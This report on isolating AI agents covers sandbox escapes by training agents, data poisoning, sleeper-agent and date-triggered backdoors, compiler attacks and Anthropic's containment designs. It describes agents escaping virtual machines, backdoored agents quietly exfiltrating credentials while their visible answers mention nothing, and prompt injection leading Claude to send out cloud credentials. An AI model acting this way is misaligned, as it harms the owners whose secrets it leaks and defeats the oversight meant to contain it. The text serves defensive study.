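The protection a one-way link provides depends on its direction. A power station can use an outward link to send readings to head office, and malicious code cannot enter through that link. An inward link keeps secrets from leaving but lets in any malicious code that arrives with the data. An inward link would not have stopped Stuxnet, which did not need to communicate with its makers.

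One-way links are awkward to use. Ordinary network software expects the receiver to confirm that each piece of data has arrived, so engineers have to install special software at both ends. The sender never learns whether a transfer succeeded, and often repeats it to be safe. An outward link also can't carry updates or commands in. Staff may start bringing them in on USB drives instead, which gives malicious code another way in.

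A guard is a computer at the boundary that controls the content of transfers as well as their direction. It inspects each transfer and lets through only what its rules allow. A strict guard might accept only temperature readings within a fixed range. More permissive guards rebuild each document from its visible content and discard anything that could run as a program. Accepting more kinds of file makes a guard more useful to staff but gives attackers more chances. Guards also delay transfers, reject some harmless files and need people to review doubtful cases.

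The guard has to read hostile files, so it can become infected. The security company in the Anthropic incident lost its credentials because its scanner for malicious packages ran one in a place where the package could reach them. An owner can limit such damage by keeping passwords off the guard and wiping it after each inspection.

Text is especially difficult for a guard to check. A guard can confirm that a field contains a number between 0 and 100, but no known rule can establish that a paragraph will not influence a language model. Rebuilding the document does not help, because the malicious part is the visible text. For a guard to protect an agent strongly, the owner has to limit transfers to fixed formats, which sacrifices much of what makes a language model useful.

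### Tests of the boundary

Engineers can also attack their own boundary to find paths they overlooked. They can check every connection from inside, compare the result with the plan, and try to send something across. Such a simple check might have revealed the live internet connection in Anthropic's evaluations. It is less likely to reveal a flaw that nobody knows about yet. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, but the agents got past it using flaws unknown to the software's makers.

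OpenAI later replaced the live internet in training with a stored copy of the web, but this boundary also failed. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that an agent got out of an environment meant to have no internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI attributed the failure to a misconfiguration and paused training of its most advanced models from 20 September until 1 October 2026.

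OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that during the pause, teams of agents running on the company's most capable models for cybersecurity searched for weaknesses. The company had kept a few connections for measurements, logging and authentication. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", and that these gave them limited forms of internet access. The agents also found ways out of the virtual machines that confined them. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened the network restrictions.

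ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports OpenAI's overall conclusion that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the company's monitors. This claim is narrower than saying that no route exists, depends on the monitors working, and comes from the company whose boundary was being tested. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents sandboxing as one layer alongside alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

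Such testing is expensive. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It reports "great cost and delays" to its research. It has set aside substantial computing power for continuous testing, because each new service or changed setting can open a path that did not exist during the last test.

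## Holding an agent in isolation until activation

Sealing off a finished copy of an agent prevents new infection from outside, but only while the copy stays sealed. Even if the copy stays clean, it can become easier to attack as it ages.

### The arithmetic of holding

Let *q* be the probability that the copy is already contaminated when the owner seals it, and *r* the daily rate at which malicious code gets through the seal and infects it. If *r* stays constant, the probability that the copy is clean after *T* days is

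$$P(T) = (1 - q)\,e^{-rT}.$$

The first factor is the chance that the copy started clean, and the second is the chance that no malicious code has got in since. The table uses invented numbers, with *q* = 0.01 throughout.

| Days in storage | Leaky seal (*r* = 0.001) | Better seal (*r* = 0.0001) | Perfect seal (*r* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 365 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

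With a perfect seal, the probability that the copy is clean stays at 0.99 however long the owner waits, because nothing gets in and storage doesn't remove malicious code that is already there. With the leaky seal, the chance of a leak reaches about 1% after 10 days, roughly equal to the chance that the copy was contaminated when it was built. After 100 days the chance of a leak is nearly 10%, so an owner who plans a long holding period gains more from a better seal than from a cleaner build.

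Real leaks are unlikely to be spread evenly over time. Most known routes across a closed boundary involve a person doing something, such as plugging in a drive or installing an update. A copy on a disk that nobody touches for a year may be safer than one that technicians service every month. For a serviced copy, counting visits makes more sense than counting days. If each visit carries a probability *p* of infection, the second factor becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ after *n* visits.

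### Missed security fixes

Software makers keep publishing fixes while the copy is in storage. Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2005), in *When Virtual is Harder than Real*, described this problem in virtual machines, which are complete computers that run as software and can be stored as files. The usual tools for installing fixes and scanning for malware needed the machine to be online. Updating a long-dormant machine therefore took a lot of work, and users often skipped it. Such machines appeared on the network briefly, caught or spread a worm, and disappeared before administrators could trace them. Garfinkel and Rosenblum argued that worms in such a network tend to persist at a low level and flare up occasionally, though they gave no measurements.

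Restoring an old copy can also undo security work by bringing back accounts that administrators had closed, passwords they had changed and malware they had removed. Two machines started from the same stored state may also use the same random numbers, and some digital signature schemes reveal the secret key if the signer uses one such number twice. An owner who starts several agents from one sealed copy therefore has to give each of them new keys and randomness.

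Systems that stay online also install security fixes late. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how soon projects using Maven, a package system for Java, adopted security fixes for packages they depended on. In the largest group, of 445 cases, a median of 105 days passed between the flaw's publication in the US National Vulnerability Database and the first proposal to update. Developers then made the change within a day. An agent stored for 100 days may therefore be no further behind on fixes than many programs in daily use.

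However, being behind on updates may matter more than it used to. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto led a team that built a prototype AI worm. In a 2026 interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Standard, he said that human attackers lack the time to go after a rarely used laptop in someone's basement, even if it is out of date. A worm that works out its own attacks can go after that laptop and then use it to reach more valuable targets.

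### Waiting for others to find contamination

If a package inside the copy is malicious, time in storage can also help, because other people who use the package may discover the problem and publish a warning before the owner activates the agent.

Package managers, the programs that fetch the libraries a project depends on, can now apply this idea by refusing any release younger than a set age, a delay called a cooldown. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) counts five JavaScript package managers that added one within six months. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates automatically, and found that 135 had adopted a cooldown by the end of April 2026, most often of seven days. In July 2026, GitHub announced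 in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* that Dependabot would wait three days by default.

The case for waiting rests on how quickly people caught past attacks. William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025, examined ten attacks. Nesbitt reports that eight had an attack window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have kept most of them from reaching users. *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) quotes Woodruff as saying that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one.

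Many attacks lasted far less than a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes how malicious versions of chalk, debug and other packages stayed available for about two hours in September 2025. Together, these packages had over two billion downloads a week. The article also cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026, which found that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that the malicious versions of Axios, another very popular package, were discovered after about three hours, and calculates that a 12-hour wait would have blocked them.

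These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because they include only attacks that somebody discovered. insanitybit adds that the figures come from a time when most users update quickly, and that attackers would adapt if everyone waited. Datadog likewise expects patient attackers to write code that stays inactive until the waiting period is over. The backdoor in the compression software xz shows that slow attacks already happen. According to insanitybit, it was found after five weeks, and only because somebody noticed a system running slowly.

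Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait depend on others to install the release and suffer the attack first. If everyone waited, nobody would be left to report an attack. This is partly right, but security companies scan new releases as soon as they appear and can find some attacks before there is a victim. How much protection would remain if everyone waited depends on how many attacks scanners can catch this way, which Woodruff's ten cases don't show.

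A cooldown can also hold back a release that fixes a dangerous flaw, so Dependabot proposes security fixes immediately. insanitybit points out that an attacker could exploit this exception by reporting a flaw in an older version, making the malicious release look like an urgent fix. Willison (2025) thinks developers should respond by following security advisories closely, which takes ongoing work.

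Waiting lets the owner of a stored agent learn more about a copy that has not changed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent has a 1% chance of being contaminated when it is sealed, and that 90% of such contamination would become public during the holding period. If no warning has appeared by the end, the chance has fallen to about 0.1%. To check for warnings without opening the seal, the owner needs a list of every component and its version, made when the agent was sealed and kept outside the seal, to compare against new advisories.

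Waiting for others to find malicious code works only for components that other people use and examine. Nobody outside is looking for malicious text in an agent's private configuration files, or for a backdoor in weights that only its owner has. Fewer people will find contamination in unusual base code. For widely used packages, most of the benefit seems to come in the first week or two, while the stored copy misses more and more fixes. A long holding period therefore requires a way to update the stored copy.

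### The server that survived NotPetya

In the best-known case of a system saved by being offline, it was offline by accident. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware reached the shipping company Maersk. Adam Banks, a former head of security there, told Computer Weekly that it infected 55,000 client machines and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. Up-to-date software alone would not have stopped it. Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) explains that the malware used stolen passwords as well as a flaw in unpatched machines. Banks said the first password it stole at Maersk belonged to an administrator with rights over the whole network, who had logged on to the infected server the day before.

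NotPetya also destroyed Maersk's copies of Active Directory, the database that a Windows network uses to recognise its users and machines. Maersk kept copies on many servers, called domain controllers, in case one failed, but the malware reached them all. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO says NotPetya devastated several unnamed US firms* quotes the company's security chief, Powell, as saying they thought they had nothing left to restart the network from.

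One Maersk domain controller survived in Lagos because a 48-hour power cut had taken it offline, Banks recalls in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. Staff removed the server, flew it to Copenhagen and rebuilt the network from it. According to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*, the server was in Ghana and Maersk lost all of its other 150 or so domain controllers. Banks and Powell, who both worked for Maersk, place the server in Lagos.

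The case shows that a disconnected copy can survive when every connected one is lost, but not how often this happens. People tell the story because a server survived, and a company whose only offline server came back an hour too early would have no such story. Suppose each of 150 servers independently has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of being offline at a given moment. The chance that all of them are online is then about 47%, so Maersk's rescue could have been only slightly more likely than not.

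The Lagos server had also been offline for two days at most. If NotPetya had spread quietly for a week before doing any damage, it would probably have infected the server too. Powell concludes, in Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, that a company needs offline backups and a routine for making sure they work.

### Restarts and re-entry

An owner may activate an agent only once, but its stored files are reloaded in every later session, so an infection can return long after activation. AgentWorm survived restarts this way. Zha and Wang found 31 kinds of stored file or record in three frameworks that could reload text between sessions. The frameworks loaded 26 of them into the part of the input that normally holds the user's request. Agents obeyed malicious text there more often than in background instructions, though Zha and Wang have not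 yet published the rates.

The owner could start every session from the original sealed copy. This would discard any infection from earlier sessions, but the agent would also lose its memory and any fixes installed since the copy was made. Zha and Wang propose a defence that lets the agent keep a memory but controls what it retrieves.

The framework labels information by origin. It treats anything from outside as tainted, along with anything the model writes after reading it. The label stays until a check outside the model clears it, because a model influenced by malicious text cannot be trusted to judge its own output.

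An ordinary program may still process a tainted file, provided it returns only a limited result, such as an error code. The framework refuses to load the file's text into a model that is free to take risky actions, such as sending messages or running commands. For each file, the permitted order of events is

$$R^{*}W^{*},$$

where *R* is a reading by the model, *W* is a write that may carry tainted content, and the asterisk means any number of times, including none. The model may read a file repeatedly until the first tainted write, and not afterwards.

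Files that the agent needs at every start are handled separately. The agent cannot change the ones that define its identity and rules, which administrators update through a signed release. New memories go into a holding area that the framework does not load. An entry moves to trusted memory only if it fits a fixed format, comes from a permitted source, applies to a permitted purpose, carries little authority and has an expiry date. A free-text instruction fails the format check.

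The agent also has to read new emails and web pages, which a rule about rereading files cannot block. After the agent reads one, the framework lets the model summarise or classify the material but denies risky actions or asks for approval before allowing them. The restriction ends when the framework clears the model's context or an outside check approves the material.

Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete its cycle under these rules. The ban on rereading stops malicious text that returns through a file, and the ban on risky actions stops text that arrives directly from outside. They assume that the framework controls every relevant reading and action, that labels persist between sessions and follow a renamed file, and that only checks outside the model can clear a label. They also assume that the framework can identify the clean files at the start. The defence therefore depends on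 the clean starting state that a holding period is meant to preserve.

The practical evidence is more limited than the proof. Zha and Wang tested the defence on one framework, against the attacks they designed it to stop. It blocked all of them and the agents could still do ordinary work, but Zha and Wang have yet to report how much it slows the agents down. The rules could also burden users. An assistant that has just read an email from a stranger would need approval to answer it, and a person who approves dozens of replies a day may stop reading them carefully. The defence could also let a false account number into trusted memory if the number is in the correct format.

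### Staged activation

Papernot recommends that developers keep new AI models disconnected from the internet at first, so that they understand how a model behaves before exposing critical infrastructure to it. He wants to protect other systems from the model, not the model from infection. He also recommends mandatory reporting of security incidents, because researchers now learn only what AI developers choose to release. Reporting matters for holding periods because an owner learns nothing by waiting if the people who discover contamination don't disclose it.

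A cautious owner can activate an agent in stages, and should update it before connecting it. The seven minutes at Maersk suggest that updating an old copy after connecting it may be too late, though that figure is for one worm spreading inside one company and is weak evidence of how soon attackers find an unpatched machine on the internet. Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed a service that would repair and scan stored virtual machines from outside while they were switched off, so that the old software was never exposed to the network. Because updates can also bring in malicious code, the owner can wait until routine ones are a week old, install urgent fixes sooner, and keep an untouched copy of the original to go back to.

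The owner then inspects the agent by comparing its files with a record made at sealing, and investigates any change that the updates do not explain. Garfinkel and Rosenblum also suggested running a stored machine in a sandbox for a while, to let configuration changes settle and check that they had not broken anything. For an agent, this is a good time to replace old passwords and keys and to test it on invented tasks. These tests may miss a backdoor triggered by activation itself or by a real customer's name.

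The owner then connects the agent to one service at a time, ideally starting with sources that supply only fixed kinds of data, such as a table of prices, and leaving email and the open web until last. The owner can let the agent read before letting it send. Garfinkel and Rosenblum wanted software outside the virtual machine to enforce such limits and to restrict the machine's network access according to what it contained. The same software could block traffic aimed at a flaw that the owner had not yet been able to repair.

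A new connection also exposes the agent to whatever the other system is exposed to, so linking it to one colleague's assistant adds a lot of exposure if that assistant reads mail from the public. Leaving some time between new connections makes it easier to work out which one caused a problem, although a few days without problems are weak evidence that a connection is safe.

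## Malicious code present before isolation begins

Isolating an agent preserves any malicious code already in it, so an owner who wants a cleaner agent has to improve the build process. Malicious code can get in at every stage of that process, through the compiler, libraries, training data, base model, model file or configuration.

### Thompson's compiler attack

Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into an executable, the file that the computer runs. Security reviewers usually read the source and assume that the executable does the same thing. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) explained how a compiler can make that assumption false without leaving a trace in any source code.

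Thompson began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can contain any amount of extra text, which it also prints.

He then showed that a compiler can pass on information that its source does not contain. The C compiler is written in C, so programmers use the existing version to build the next one. Suppose they want the compiler to accept a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. They write 11 into the source, build the compiler and install it. They can then replace the number in the source with the symbol, because the installed compiler already translates the symbol into 11. Each new executable still contains the number, even though it no longer appears in the source.

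Malicious code can persist in the same way. Thompson changed the compiler to recognise the source of the Unix login program and add a hidden password to the executable. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added another that recognised the source of the compiler itself and put both changes into the new executable. After building and installing this compiler once, he could delete both changes from the source. Every compiler later built with it would still contain them, and every login program compiled with those compilers would accept his password.

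An air gap does not protect against this attack. Even if an owner read every line of an agent's source and built the agent in a room without a network, an infected compiler in that room could infect the agent. Thompson added that an attacker could use an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode just as well, and that malicious code becomes harder to detect the closer it is to the hardware.

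The attack can fail if programmers change the login program or the compiler so much that the malicious code no longer recognises it. Cohen suggested doing this on purpose, by writing versions too different for the malicious code to recognise in the time available.

### Wheeler's check with a second compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a more systematic defence from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Suppose the owner suspects a compiler *A*, has its source code *s*, and also has an independent compiler *T*. Let *C*(*s*, *T*) stand for the executable that *T* produces from *s*. The owner compiles the same source twice,

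$$A_1 = C(s, T), \qquad A_2 = C(s, A_1),$$

and compares *A*₂ with *A* bit by bit.

*A*₁ will usually differ greatly from *A*, because two compilers rarely translate a program into the same machine instructions. But if *A* is clean, *A*₁ and *A* both do what the source specifies and produce the same output from the same input, so *A*₂ should match *A* exactly. If *A* contains Thompson's hidden code, *A*₂ will lack it and the files will differ. This version of the check assumes that the suppliers built *A* from its own source. If they used an older compiler, the owner compiles that compiler's source in the first step.

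The check is reliable only if the second compiler, the machine it runs on and the program that compares the files contain no malicious code that affects the result. Other faults in them are acceptable, and the second compiler can be too slow for daily use. It must also interpret the source in the same way as the original, including any non-standard features. The compiler under test must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. Wheeler recommends running the check on machines with no outside network connection.

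Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler in wide use, and a small one that contained a deliberate attack. The GCC files did not match at first. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process copied one library from an earlier stage instead of rebuilding it, so the executable mixed the output of two compilers. Once he corrected this, the files matched bit for bit. A mismatch therefore calls for investigation but does not prove an attack.

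A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to check the source for malicious code. Reviewing one version may not be enough, because an attacker could add self-copying code to one release and delete it from the source of the next, while it continued to spread through the executables. Wheeler proposes repeating the check on every release before anyone uses it to compile other software.

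### Infected libraries

A clean compiler will still compile a malicious library, and most agents contain many libraries that other people wrote. According to Matsuoka, the worm Shai-Hulud 2.0 compromised 796 JavaScript packages in November 2025, which together had more than 20 million weekly downloads. It stole credentials and copied itself into other packages. If it could do neither, it destroyed files in the user's home directory.

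An owner who installed one of these packages while building an agent could have isolated the agent with the worm already inside. A holding period gives other users time to discover such a package, but the owner still has to replace it and inspect anything it may have changed.

### Poisoned training data

Wheeler's check has no good equivalent for a model's weights. Nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, and training a model twice rarely produces identical weights. Even an exact match would show only that the weights came from the stated data, which could itself contain malicious examples.

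Developers collect much of this data from the public web, where strangers can change it. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of it, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

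The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The other half, all at the two smallest sizes, received half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, each pairing a trigger phrase with meaningless text. They wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

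The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The table shows the small share of the training data that 250 documents make up, at an average of 1,680 tokens each.

| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
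| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These results make poisoning more plausible, but they do not show that 250 documents could make a leading model steal passwords. Producing gibberish is much simpler than finding a password and sending it out, and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

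### Backdoors in a base model

An owner who downloads a base model also downloads any backdoor in it. The developer could have planted the backdoor, as could anyone who fine-tuned, merged or compressed the model before passing it on. A model can also pick up traits from text that another model generated.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of such backdoors, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write flawed software when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Matsuoka reports that the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Hubinger's team tried to remove the backdoor with fine-tuning on good behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour and trained the model not to respond to them. None of these methods worked reliably. In some cases, adversarial training made the model better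 at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it no longer revealed the backdoor.

Backdoors can control actions as well as text. In *BadAgent*, another experiment that Matsuoka summarises, triggers caused agents to download malware or buy a product the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded in more than 85% of trials, and usually in more than 90% after the researchers fine-tuned the agents on clean data. The attackers needed no more than 500 malicious examples, but in the main experiments these made up half of the fine-tuning data. Owners could have noticed that if they had supplied the data themselves, but not if they had downloaded the finished agent.

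### Model files and configuration

JFrog's discovery showed that loading a model file can run malicious code even if the weights are clean. Pickle, a common Python format, allows files to run code when they are loaded. Hugging Face and other sites scan for malicious files, but Matsuoka notes that the security firm ReversingLabs found some that evaded the scanners.

Owners can avoid this problem by using a format that cannot contain programs, such as Safetensors, which stores the weights and a short description of their layout. This blocks one path for ordinary malware but does not prevent a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoor consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model. Model packages also often include templates that arrange text for the model, and the software around the model may interpret these as instructions. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face used a malicious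 template in a dataset's configuration, so owners need to check these smaller files too.

The agent's own configuration is added last. Matsuoka describes an attacker who, in July 2025, got an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant Q. Only a syntax error prevented it from running. In May 2026, a different worm added commands to the startup settings of coding agents so that its code ran again at the start of each session. Another study examined 98,380 extensions in two public registries and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

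The memory or reference documents that an agent consults can also hold a backdoor. *AgentPoison* reports experiments in which malicious examples made up less than 0.1% of these records, yet the attack succeeded in more than 80% of trials on average and hardly affected the agent's normal work. Checking the model's weights against the developer's published fingerprint will not detect poisoned records, because they are stored separately from the weights.

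### Triggers and the holding period

Malicious code can wait before it does damage. Cohen described a virus that would spread quietly until a set date and then stop every infected machine. He warned that a long delay could make backups useless, because they would contain the virus too.

In *SilentCall* (2026), Pallakonda and colleagues gave agents a backdoor with a similar trigger. The agents worked correctly until the system date reached a chosen year, then sent out credentials alongside the action the user requested. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that the agents sent out credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in their visible answers.

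Other triggers respond to signs that the agent is in use outside the laboratory. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) used the agent's stated location, its network address and the user's language as triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that becomes active when someone fine-tunes the model. An owner who fine-tunes a base model after testing it could set off such a backdoor.

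Quiet behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent is clean. Let *q* be the chance that the agent is contaminated, and *m* the chance that a contaminated agent would behave normally throughout the tests. If nothing suspicious happens, the chance of contamination becomes

$$q' = \frac{qm}{qm + 1 - q}.$$

Suppose *q*, the chance that an agent is contaminated, is 1% before testing. If the tests would expose nine out of ten contaminated agents, *m*, the chance of missing one, is 0.1, and finding nothing lowers the chance of contamination to about 0.1%. If the backdoor activates only on a date after the tests, *m* is 1 and the chance stays at 1%. The same is true if the agent is only kept in storage, because an agent that isn't running has no behaviour to observe.

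Setting the clock forward on a test copy may expose a simple date trigger, but it would not expose the backdoors that Price and colleagues built in 2024. Those backdoors responded to news headlines from after the end of the model's training data, and testers cannot know future headlines. A long holding period makes this problem worse, since an agent sealed in January and activated in December will encounter almost a year of unfamiliar news at once.

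### Detecting and removing backdoors

An inspector who cannot guess the trigger can look for traces of it inside the model. Microsoft developed a scanner that relies on models tending to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for recurring pieces, and tests which ones act like triggers. According to Matsuoka, it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The scanner did less well on backdoors that inserted varied flaws into software, and Microsoft tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

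Finding the general subject of a trigger may be enough to reject a model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". Its method ranked phrases about deployment as the most likely triggers, although none of them activated the backdoor.

How closely a guess must match the trigger depends on how the attacker trained the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger also set off the backdoors it tested. But in the models that Souly and colleagues trained, phrases that resembled the trigger usually did not set off the backdoor. A careful attacker can probably make a backdoor so precise that casual guessing will not find it.

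Researchers can also monitor a model's internal state. Matsuoka cites simple statistical tests that could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% where chance would score 50%. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models that switched language on a trigger. The internal features that revealed the trigger did not always control the response, but switching off certain other features suppressed it. Such monitoring works when the trigger arrives, so it is more useful after activation than before sealing.

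Backdoor removal has also improved since *Sleeper Agents*. A method called targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal state during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. In Matsuoka's account, it removed backdoors more effectively than earlier methods, even when the trigger was unknown. But it does not guarantee that a particular model is clean, and an attacker who knows how a detector or removal method works can design a backdoor to withstand it.

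### Cohen's proof about virus detection

Cohen proved that no procedure can correctly sort all programs into viruses and harmless ones. For any proposed procedure *D*, an attacker could write a program that runs *D* on itself and infects other programs only if *D* classifies it as harmless. *D* is wrong in either case, because the program spreads if *D* classifies it as harmless and infects nothing if *D* classifies it as a virus.

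Watching what programs do, instead of reading their code, does not solve the problem of detecting malicious code. A compiler that builds a new version of itself fits Cohen's definition of a virus, though it is usually harmless. It may act maliciously only on certain inputs, as in Thompson's attack, so the observer would have to know in advance which inputs are dangerous.

The proof rules out only a detector that is always right. A scanner can find a particular virus by looking for a known piece of its code, although the attacker can then change that piece. A detector can also catch many viruses if its users accept some misses and false alarms. False alarms do less harm before sealing than they do later, because nobody depends on the agent yet. The owner can reject every doubtful component and look for a replacement.

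Cohen's proof concerns general programs and does not apply directly to a model's weights. A model with fixed weights and a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so testing them all is possible in principle but not in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens.

### Demonstrated parts and an undemonstrated whole

In an August 2026 preprint, Matsuoka examines whether hidden malicious code could turn a large number of agents destructive at once. He calls this "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns soldiers against their commanders. A dormant rule would first reach many agents through a shared model or extension, through poisoned memory, or from agent to agent. A later message would activate it, and the agents would delete every file and backup they had permission to change.

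Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step separately. He does not treat proof of every step as proof that the steps work together, because a method that works in one experiment may fail when combined with others.

| Step or scenario | Strongest evidence in Matsuoka's review |
|---|---|
| Backdoor in weights that survives further training | Controlled experiments |
| Backdoor in an agent's memory or reference documents | Controlled experiments |
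| Destructive instruction in an official agent extension | Real incident, though the instruction failed to run |
| Worm in software packages that can destroy files | Real incident |
| Learned backdoor in the weights of a publicly released model | No confirmed case |
| Dormant rule that turns many agents destructive at once | No case; combined on paper only |

His review covers sources up to 5 August 2026. The lack of a confirmed backdoor in a released model is only modestly reassuring, because current methods could easily miss one. It also means nobody can yet estimate how common such backdoors are. Malicious packages and extensions are a more immediate concern for an owner preparing an agent for storage, because people have already found them in public use.

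Matsuoka also identifies measures that would each stop the scenario on their own, however the rule had spread. One is limiting the agent's permissions, provided that software outside the model enforces the limits. Even an agent with a perfectly hidden backdoor cannot delete a backup that its account has no permission to change. Checking released models would not be enough, because an attacker could still poison an agent's memory later.

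## Isolating agents that are already running

An agent at work has to read emails, web pages or files, so its owner can no longer keep all outside information away from it. The owner can still isolate it partially by closing some paths. Cohen's proof applies only when every path is closed, so it does not guarantee protection for a partially isolated agent. The amount of protection depends on which paths the owner closes.

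### What an owner can still close off

An owner can limit the files a running agent uses, the network connections it makes, the credentials it holds and its contact with other agents. The owner can set separate limits on which files the agent reads and which it changes. Limits on changes matter more for infection, because malicious code needs somewhere to stay between sessions. Network limits control which outside systems the agent can reach, so they can keep stolen data from leaving and stop an infected agent from contacting new victims. Withholding a credential protects it even if every other limit fails, because the agent has no copy to leak. Limits on contact with other agents cover both the messages the agent reads from them and the machines and accounts it shares with them.

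Software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because an attacker who keeps trying can get past a model that resists almost every individual attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) explains that training and similar measures affect what a model tends to do, while limits on its environment affect what it can do. Anthropic reports that on one test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when they could make 100 attempts and adapt them.

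### Three arrangements at Anthropic

Anthropic isolates its agents differently in three products.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Access to the user's disk | What remains after a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | None | No files from the container |
| Claude Code | Sandbox on the user's computer | Can read files, but write only in the project folder | Changes to the project folder |
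| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Only a folder the user selects and a settings folder | Changes to those folders |

Anthropic designed these arrangements mainly to limit the damage an agent can do. Their effect on infection depends on how long saved files last, which is shown in the last column. Malicious text that an agent saves in the claude.ai container disappears with the container, but text saved in a project folder is still there the next day.

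Claude Code originally had no sandbox and asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Anthropic then added a sandbox, which blocks network access by default and lets the agent work inside the project folder without asking. This cut the number of requests by 84%.

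Cowork is for office workers, who often cannot judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic gave it fixed limits and kept the user's credentials outside its virtual machine. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that directs the agent's work outside, but kept the code that the agent executes inside. Anthropic considers the resulting loss of security minimal. Companies' security software cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators have to collect records afterwards instead of watching the agent live.

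The failures Anthropic describes mostly involved paths it had left open. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Little marked the instructions as an attack, because they came from Claude's own user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the files Claude could read and the addresses it could contact would have stopped the attack.

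Cowork did limit those addresses, but it had to allow Anthropic's own servers in order to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's account on those servers. The filter checked the destination but not which account was being used. Anthropic now checks that each request carries the virtual machine's own temporary credential. In three other cases, Claude Code processed settings from a downloaded project before asking whether the user trusted it.

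Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up well, while the parts it had written itself were the weak points. The company is describing its own products, but its account is useful because it gives specific failures. The account also describes a problem that none of the three arrangements fully solves: agents keep more and more information in files between sessions, and malicious text in any of those files loads again at the next start.

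### The AgentWorm experiment

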